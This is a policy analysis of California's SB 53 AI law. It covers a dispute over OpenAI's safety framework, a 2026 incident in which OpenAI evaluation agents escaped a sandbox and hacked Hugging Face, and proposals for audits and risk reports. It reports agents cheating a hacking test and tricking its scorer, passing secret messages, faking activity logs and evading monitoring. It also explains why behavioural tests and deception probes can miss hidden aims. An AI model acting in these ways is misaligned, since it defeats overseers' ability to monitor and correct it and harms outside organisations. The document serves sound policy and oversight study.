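OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, that it was treating its new coding model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has a table of the safeguards each level requires.

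For a model with a High cyber rating, the table lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use within the company. These safeguards are precautions in case the model deceives its developer or sabotages the developer's work. Separate entries cover criminals who might misuse the model.

In the next column, OpenAI explained that models able to get round its technical restraints "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". That sentence begins with the condition "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of steps, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

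The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it in a later version.

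Both readings have some support in the table. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so an entry could plausibly apply only where the risk beside it exists, and OpenAI had tied that risk to autonomy. But OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguard entries themselves, such as requiring safeguards against misuse only "for external deployment", and it attached no autonomy condition to the misalignment entry. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report on any model that has this capability and a High rating in any category, so the cyber entry adds little on OpenAI's reading. The watchdog's reading seems more natural. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

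At least one reader had been unsure about the same entry ten months before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but added "probably".

OpenAI's defence also depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model succeeded in 80 per cent of the company's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this performance suggested better long-horizon autonomy. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed it making continued progress over tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one benchmark run by the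 security firm Irregular. When it stopped early in Irregular's other tests, it had often given up or asked for hints.

OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed that it did. It also couldn't measure the model's autonomy reliably, but in that case it concluded that the model didn't have enough to matter.

If the watchdog's reading is right, the system card contains much of the evidence for a violation. In it, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use was not in real time, and that it would therefore not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

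SB 53 gives courts little guidance on how to read an ambiguous framework. Its exemption for statements made in good faith protects a company accused of misleading the public, but does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes. That might favour the stricter reading, but the instruction applies to the act, not to documents that companies write.

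No public ruling or penalty has followed. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In September Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, still described the violation as a claim made by some people. The office may have an open investigation, a closed one or none.

Meanwhile, OpenAI changed which document California can enforce by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designating it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside the new one, much as Anthropic had kept its older policy in December. The new framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases". In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures, and the section has no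 equivalent of the disputed entry.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. The new framework is stricter in one respect, because it uses roughly SB 53's threshold for severe harm, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to the coalition, OpenAI had not updated the older framework by September, so it still lacked the clarification OpenAI had promised in February.

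SB 53 did little to make the underlying facts public. OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the act became law, and had also issued system cards for earlier models. But the act allowed the Midas Project to allege a violation of the law and not just a broken promise. OpenAI may have added its note about the ambiguous wording because of that legal threat, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that the complaint changed how the company guarded the model.

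### Who knew about the July breach, and when

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test.

The dates up to 7 July in the table come from Not For Private Gain, which relied largely on OpenAI's later disclosures. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

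| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents are exchanging messages on an improvised internal board | An OpenAI team notices during May but does not understand its significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation and advise that stopping it is not required | OpenAI |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server; the repair wipes the message board | OpenAI |
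| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations; the agents find another way to communicate | OpenAI knows that the evaluations are running |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | The public learns of the attack, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
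| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | The public |

If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, SB 53 would have given the company until 4 August to report it. On that timeline, OpenAI told the public two weeks before the law could have required even a confidential report. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise what its agents had done.

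A warning in June would have been more useful. California's 15-day deadline, counted from 27 June, would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline, like those in New York and Illinois, would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. But a short deadline helps only if the law covers early signs of trouble and staff recognise them. OpenAI's staff saw the messages in May and did not understand what they meant.

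### Was it a critical safety incident?

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The agents stole credentials and copied private code, but no one has publicly reported that they took a frontier model's weights or that anyone was hurt.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises also counts. The agents' behaviour matches two kinds of event in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the definition also requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The act includes intangible property, so stolen code might count as lost property, but no public account describes losses anywhere near $1 billion.

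A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI itself called the breach a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". But without a death or injury, this clause doesn't apply, even if a company loses control completely.

Only the clause on deceptive models arguably fits, and it is easy to overlook. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published the week OpenAI spoke, described the reporting duty as covering only events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The agents seem to have used deception against OpenAI's monitoring, as the clause requires. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's report on the breach describes them leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs. One of the models was unreleased, but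 the definition doesn't depend on release.

The exception for evaluations is harder to apply. The act excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception applies only to the deception clause, so a test that caused a death could still be reportable. This is narrower than KQED's description, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how well the models could hack. As KQED pointed out, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

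The exception better fits an earlier test at Anthropic, which KQED also describes. A researcher asked an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The exception would clearly cover any deception in the escape the researcher had asked for, but it is less clear whether it would cover what the model did next.

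OpenAI could reply that escaping from a closed computer system is a kind of hacking, so an evaluation of advanced hacking was designed to elicit it. That argument is weaker for the events of May because, according to Not For Private Gain, the models that first gained unauthorised access to the internet were still in training and did so by exploiting their training environment.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act doesn't define the baseline for that increase. About 700 agents took part in an attack that nobody had ordered, which surely makes a catastrophe seem more likely than most people had thought. But an official could answer that stealing a company's code falls far short of killing 50 people. The wording plausibly supports reporting the breach, but a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised against it.

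### The state's explanation

On 10 August the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. It is unclear from this remark whether he thought the evaluation exception applied or the increase in risk was too small, and a company deciding whether to report a similar event would need to know which.

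A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There is good reason to keep the duty narrow, because AI companies deal with ordinary security problems all the time, and a small office that received a report on each one could easily miss the serious ones. But in this breach the attackers were the company's own models, acting without instructions, which is the kind of event that led people to want a frontier AI law.

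The outcome also fits poorly with legislators' stated aim. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, incident reporting would ensure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". An event can be high-risk before it causes severe harm, but three of the four clauses in the final text apply only if harm has occurred.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for reporting an incident when the legislature passed the act. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so her doubt matters more for the documents that companies send to the state in confidence. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, but that permission does not mention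 the summaries of risk from internal use, so even a committee chair has no clear way to find out whether OpenAI filed them.

Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the act was strong. In September he told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

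### Similar breaches elsewhere

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar incident. According to The Next Web, none of these events triggered SB 53 either. The public therefore learned of the earliest Anthropic breach only because the company chose to disclose it, about three months after it happened.

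These incidents fit the deception clause even less well than OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain says that Anthropic's and Meta's models got out after someone accidentally left them in an environment without proper isolation. A model in that position doesn't need to deceive its developer to get out, though the company it breaks into may suffer just as much. Legislators wrote the clause to detect models that turn against their developers, so it can easily miss such accidents.

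OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic and Meta to make their own disclosures, which followed within days or weeks, when journalists and officials were already asking how often such incidents happened. But voluntary disclosure had gaps. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had previously disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it.

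### What the attorneys general did

On 3 August, a week before the hearing, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material about the breach and earlier incidents. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop evaluations that push its models towards advanced attacks until it could show that it can run them responsibly.

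The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. None of their 15 states has a law like SB 53. In Utah, one of the 15, a disclosure bill had died in the state Senate earlier in the year. The attorneys general relied on news reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's announcement for their facts. Once the victim and OpenAI had spoken publicly, officials could threaten legal action without any report under a disclosure law.

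In its letter, the coalition asked OpenAI only to keep its records, not to hand them over or publish them, although *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, presents the letter as a demand for transparency. Keeping them could help in a later lawsuit, but the letter gave the public no new information.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sign the letter. By early September he had opened his own investigation, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that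 does not mention SB 53.

Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI from before the act took effect. In October 2025 OpenAI completed its restructuring as a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured 20 concessions before allowing the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. A safety committee of the nonprofit parent can require safeguards or stop a model's release.

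These terms limit OpenAI's decisions more directly than SB 53 does. The coalition argues that the breach raises doubts about whether OpenAI followed them, especially because OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July after seeing warning signs. The coalition doesn't know what the safety committee was told, so its argument supports an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. In February, Bonta's office had already said the state had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of OpenAI's products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. OpenAI agreed to the terms as part of its own restructuring, so they give the state no similar power over Anthropic or Meta.

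SB 53 could still be relevant to the investigation, because a large developer must follow its framework whether or not an event is reportable. OpenAI's new framework covers some internal risks from models that evade oversight. But it is hard to prove in court that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" mitigations. The disputed entry in the older framework would have given the state a more specific promise to enforce.

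### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI changed much more after the July breach than after the February complaint. In an August post, OpenAI said it had immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. It said it was also raising security standards in the environments where it trains and tests models, and that this had brought great cost and delays to its research. According to The Next Web, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

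These changes can't be credited to the reporting duty if it did not apply. OpenAI had enough reason to act without it, because its agents had attacked another company, the victim had gone to the police, and the story was in the news around the world. The act's other duties may have influenced OpenAI's lawyers or managers, but there is no public account of this.

The February dispute looks more important after July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. OpenAI had written in its framework that a model with advanced hacking skills might need extra safeguards because it might bypass restraints such as "sandboxing or monitoring services". According to Not For Private Gain, the company has also acknowledged that its tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The breach shows that OpenAI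 had identified a real danger more than a year earlier. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards, because the models named in July were newer.

### What two cases cannot prove

Both cases involve OpenAI, but they can't show that it is less careful than its competitors. The February dispute began partly because OpenAI had made a specific promise and then published a candid note about it. A company with a vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project less to challenge. The July breach became public because Hugging Face noticed it. If another developer's agents have broken into a company that never noticed, that breach is missing from any comparison.

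The two cases also can't measure deterrence. If a developer cancelled a dangerous test in March because its lawyers worried about SB 53, there would be no incident to study. Even a developer that kept good internal records might never say why it cancelled the test.

California may know more than the public does. By 21 July the act had been in force for more than six months, long enough for OpenAI to have sent the state two quarterly summaries of risk from internal use if it followed the default schedule. A summary might have mentioned the agents' message board, or it might have described OpenAI's controls in general terms without mentioning it. Employees may also have reported concerns to the attorney general. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. Snow's testimony shows that his office thought OpenAI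 had no duty to file an incident report, but it does not rule out that the state received information in other ways.

The first official figures on incidents are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general must begin producing anonymised reports on employees' disclosures at the same time. If the Office of Emergency Services applies the threshold as it did in August, its first yearly summary could record no incidents for a year in which three developers' models broke into other organisations' systems.

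## Outside checks, and whether disclosure rules lead to them

California's legislators could fix several faults in SB 53 by rewriting a few clauses, for example to require reports on a fixed schedule instead of at each release, and to make companies keep the evidence after an incident. The other main weakness is that readers have only the developer's word for what it tested and found. Better wording won't fix this, because someone independent has to see the evidence, and so far outsiders have mostly seen what companies chose to show them. Stronger rules have followed SB 53, including a compulsory audit in Illinois, but it is hard to say how much SB 53 contributed to these rules, because the alarming events of 2026 may also have prompted them.

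### Duties tied to a model's release

SB 53 ties the model report to a model's release, which was convenient because companies were already testing models and writing system cards then. But much of the danger comes before release. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as the company has trained it, and a model can work against its developer while staff use it in-house. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was not yet public.

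A release deadline can also make the report worse. Companies put heavy pressure on anyone whose unfinished work delays a launch, so safety researchers may spend a week on an assessment that would take a month to do properly. Managers may come to see a model as harmless until customers can use it. A company might even hold back its most capable model to avoid the duties that come with release, though it would lose the sales.

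Legislators could avoid the rush by requiring a public report every quarter, or within a month of each release. They could extend the requirement to any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the company's public ones and that staff have used for more than a set period. OpenAI proposed a change in this direction in August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation.

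Some scheduled reports would still arrive after the danger had begun. Requiring reports before any internal use would prevent that, but the rush would return at an earlier stage, and companies would resist the rule more strongly. A schedule works only if a company's security is already good enough for the models it might train in the next six months. At the rate Fist and colleagues estimate, those models could have more than twice the hacking ability of today's.

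LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. At OpenAI, a server repair in early July wiped the message board the agents had been using. A duty to preserve evidence might have saved it, if staff had realised they were dealing with an incident.

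Europe has a similar problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European duty to report incidents depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

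### Risk reports and safety cases

Legislators also have to decide what kind of document to require. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. A risk report, as Redwood Research defines it, collects evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future, whether it suggests the risk is high or low. It would include interviews with employees and describe incidents, security failures, broken commitments, and any dangers that there is too little evidence to rule out. It would not have to include a conclusion about how large the risk is.

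Suppose a company tests its model on 100 tasks where it could sabotage code, and the model does something odd in five of them. If the company is writing a safety case, it has a reason to explain the five away, but in a risk report it has to describe them, even if nobody at the company can explain them.

Redwood Research prefers risk reports partly because of this difference. It expects that a company that couldn't make a good safety case would usually go ahead anyway, so the company's researchers would be pressured to write a bad one. It also thinks companies' current safety policies are so weak and vague that finding a company compliant would mean little.

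Supporters of safety cases reply that the burden of proof belongs on the developer. When there is little evidence either way, people are more likely to see a reason to stop if the company has to show that its system is safe than if others have to show that it is dangerous. The company also controls whether anyone looks for evidence of danger. Redwood Research agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to act. It suggests that developers say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

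Whether a safety case or a fuller collection of evidence is better probably depends on whether anyone can refuse the model. A licensing authority can refuse a model whose safety case fails, which gives the developer a reason to make a good one. Nobody can refuse a model under SB 53, so the evidence would be more useful to readers than an argument for a decision the company has already made. SB 53 currently requires neither document, only summaries of assessments.

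A full risk report with outside review would be expensive, so Redwood Research is sympathetic to requiring one only once AI speeds up AI research substantially, for instance by 50%, or could do some entry-level technical jobs. It is also sympathetic to requiring one once nobody can confidently rule out a catastrophe, a point it thinks every frontier company has already reached. Either way, it wants companies to practise now, before anyone has to rely on the reports.

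### What to share before release, and with whom

The federal government already sees some models early. An executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process that gives the government access for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the details secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that such reviews are reasonable but calls for officials to publish the thresholds that trigger them. The paper compares this with export controls, under which the government published the strength of encryption it restricted but kept its assessment methods classified.

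Redwood Research applies the same idea to companies. A developer would publish its redaction rules, and outside reviewers would read the full risk report and tell the public whether the redactions remove important evidence. States may need few new systems to share information with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

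Combining these proposals gives a workable division:

| Information | Who could see it before release | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that trigger a government review | Everyone | The same |
| A dangerous capability in an unreleased model | State and federal officials, in confidence | A description in the next scheduled report |
| Risk report | Outside reviewers, in full | A redacted version with the reviewers' comments |
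| Test questions about weapons | Government testers and a few cleared reviewers | What the test measures and how the model did |
| Code and training methods | Auditors on the company's premises | Nothing |

Under this arrangement, rivals would learn little about unreleased models, so it would speed up a race less than early public disclosure would. But the public would have to rely on people who can't disclose everything they have seen, so it matters a great deal that those people are independent.

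### What an auditor can check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result applies more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

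A developer might state in a model report that experts failed to get useful help from the model with a biological weapon. A reader can only decide whether to believe this, but an auditor could look up how long the experts tried, whether they tested the released version, and whether another team got a different result. The auditor could also interview staff and read the records of the decision to release.

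Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would get more access and assess risk across the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits today can therefore catch careless or exaggerated claims but might miss deliberate deception.

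An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding carry an expiry condition. They also worry about companies that pay their own auditors and shop around for a lenient one, and they want a nonprofit body with government-approved standards to supervise the auditors. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that would conduct such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the idea. That is a reason to check their account of how much auditors can do, but it doesn't weaken the point that readers cannot inspect confidential records.

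The Illinois audit is narrower. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it in the summary *United States* as an audit of compliance. If a developer's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor may be able to confirm only that the company considered them appropriate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that audits, too, depend on groundwork that OpenAI's federal blueprint leaves out.

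### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Even an auditor who can run any test on a model may not learn whether it has a hidden aim. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model that conceals such an aim during tests produces the same record as a model without one.

Suppose that out of 100 models, 90 have no hidden aim, five hide one badly and five hide one well. Tests catch all five that hide it badly. Five of the 95 models that pass still have one, so testing has cut the risk that a model has a hidden aim from 10 per cent to about 5. Repeating the same kind of test will not reduce the risk further, because those five models pass every time.

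Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. They object to relying on these tests for claims that something is absent. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a rule's evidence presupposes and the access independent verifiers can get. They put SB 53 in their worst category, for rules whose gap nobody can close with the tools verifiers currently use at scale.

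This criticism of SB 53 is a little unfair, because the act only requires developers to summarise the assessments they made, not to prove that a model has no hidden aim. But a reader who sees "we found no evidence of deception" may well take it as proof that there is none, and the act does nothing to prevent that mistake.

Access to a model's internal workings could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple statistical tests applied to the activity inside a model, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In ordinary use, most alarms could still be false. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, and somebody would have to read them all. Seth and Sankarapu think the science of looking inside models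 is too immature to close the gap alone, and they recommend adding this kind of inspection to voluntary access agreements before making it a legal duty.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much outsiders can learn with limited access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI had first offered two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

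They could study the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting their cheats. One agent refused to take part after concluding that another's behaviour was malicious. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but couldn't have discovered any of this from its own systems.

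OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators' report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as the week of 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' messages. For the excluded weeks, the public depends on OpenAI's technical report, which covers the full two months in less depth, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

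Wijk and colleagues also limited their stated subject to how the models behaved. That subject leaves out how OpenAI's managers decided to resume testing on 7 July, which a regulator would probably ask about first.

The three investigators had six days, and about 1,200 agents had used the message board in the week of the attack. Even if all three worked eight hours a day, they had about seven minutes per agent. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI models, using an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). Those models were similar to the ones under investigation. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. The investigators acknowledged in their report that AI agents have much worse judgment than human researchers.

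The investigators protected an important part of their independence by stating in their report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers still can't check the missing material themselves, but they can rely on the investigators' word about it rather than the company's.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that investigators in a fuller inquiry should ask which safeguards were active, whether models colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*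 compared the investigation's terms unfavourably with the National Transportation Safety Board's access after an air crash, and suggested that the law should require such access after sufficiently severe incidents. SB 53 does not require it, but a legislature could add that requirement without also requiring routine audits.

### The assessments of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that Sam Altman had promised more in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.

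Apollo's terms are the clearest. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three questions concern claims that something is absent, which behavioural tests support poorly. But Apollo will also see training data, monitoring records and earlier versions of some models.

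OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence is a sensible rule against rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

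Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security and intellectual property, and will choose which staff the assessors may speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. These are serious limits, although four months is far longer than six days. The larger problem is that OpenAI could offer worse terms next time, and a competitor does not have to allow an outside assessment at all.

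### Reporting from inside the company

Employees are there every day, so they can notice things that visiting assessors miss. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees a colleague switch off a monitoring tool doesn't qualify unless safety is part of the engineer's job. Contractors and the staff of outside assessors are probably excluded too, since the act refers to employees. Whether the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May would have qualified depends on its members' jobs.

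This restriction could matter a good deal. Suppose ten people know about a serious problem and only two have protection. If a protected person has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it and an unprotected one 2 per cent, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is about 31 per cent. If all ten had protection, it would be about 65 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

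General whistleblower law may give other staff some protection when they report a breach of the act. They are less protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, which is common under rules that let developers write their own safety standards. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who warns a journalist or an outside assessor.

According to Tam, Connecticut has passed a narrower law than California's, focused on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection. California could extend its whistleblower protection to everyone who works on frontier models, including contractors, and to anything they tell an auditor. This would be one of the less burdensome amendments, and it would improve audits because auditors learn little from staff who are afraid to answer.

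Whistleblowers still can't replace an audit. Each knows only part of the company, may be mistaken, and depends on an official to follow up.

### Do disclosure rules lead to stronger ones?

Supporters often describe disclosure as a first step. Reports might give legislators the evidence they need for stricter rules, and written promises give an auditor something to check. Critics answer that legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and that companies can point to their compliance when someone proposes further rules.

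Two think-tank reports from late 2026 favour the first view. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote treats SB 53 as a source of evidence for later policies. It recommends strengthening the bodies that test and assess models, making sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Three contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

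The other report is *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That reason does not imply that a second step will follow, because it will also count against prescriptive rules next year if AI keeps changing this quickly. Under Carnegie's reasoning, by contrast, the case for stricter rules can become stronger as evidence accumulates.

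State laws look like a series of steps toward outside checks. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's amended RAISE Act followed in March 2026 with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois added the yearly audit in July. Two California bills concern the auditors themselves. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors the group hopes for to financial accounting firms.

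In September, after OpenAI's request in August, six companies promised in a White House accord to set up internal oversight teams, use outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for their reports. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for legislation with safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

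SB 1047 gives a way to measure how far these steps have gone. The law firm ZwillGen lists the main duties that SB 53 left out, to which the table adds the earlier bill's ban on risky releases:

| Missing from SB 53 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Law in Illinois, from 2028; proposed in Congress; voluntary under the White House accord |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Law in New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
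| Ability to shut a model down completely | Proposed in Congress |
| Safety procedures before training | In none of the three state laws |
| Penalties based on the cost of computing | In none of the three state laws |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | In none of the three state laws |

Both duties that have returned as law concern information. So far, then, disclosure rules have led to faster and better-checked disclosure, but not to limits on what developers may build or release.

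### Why the sequence does not prove cause

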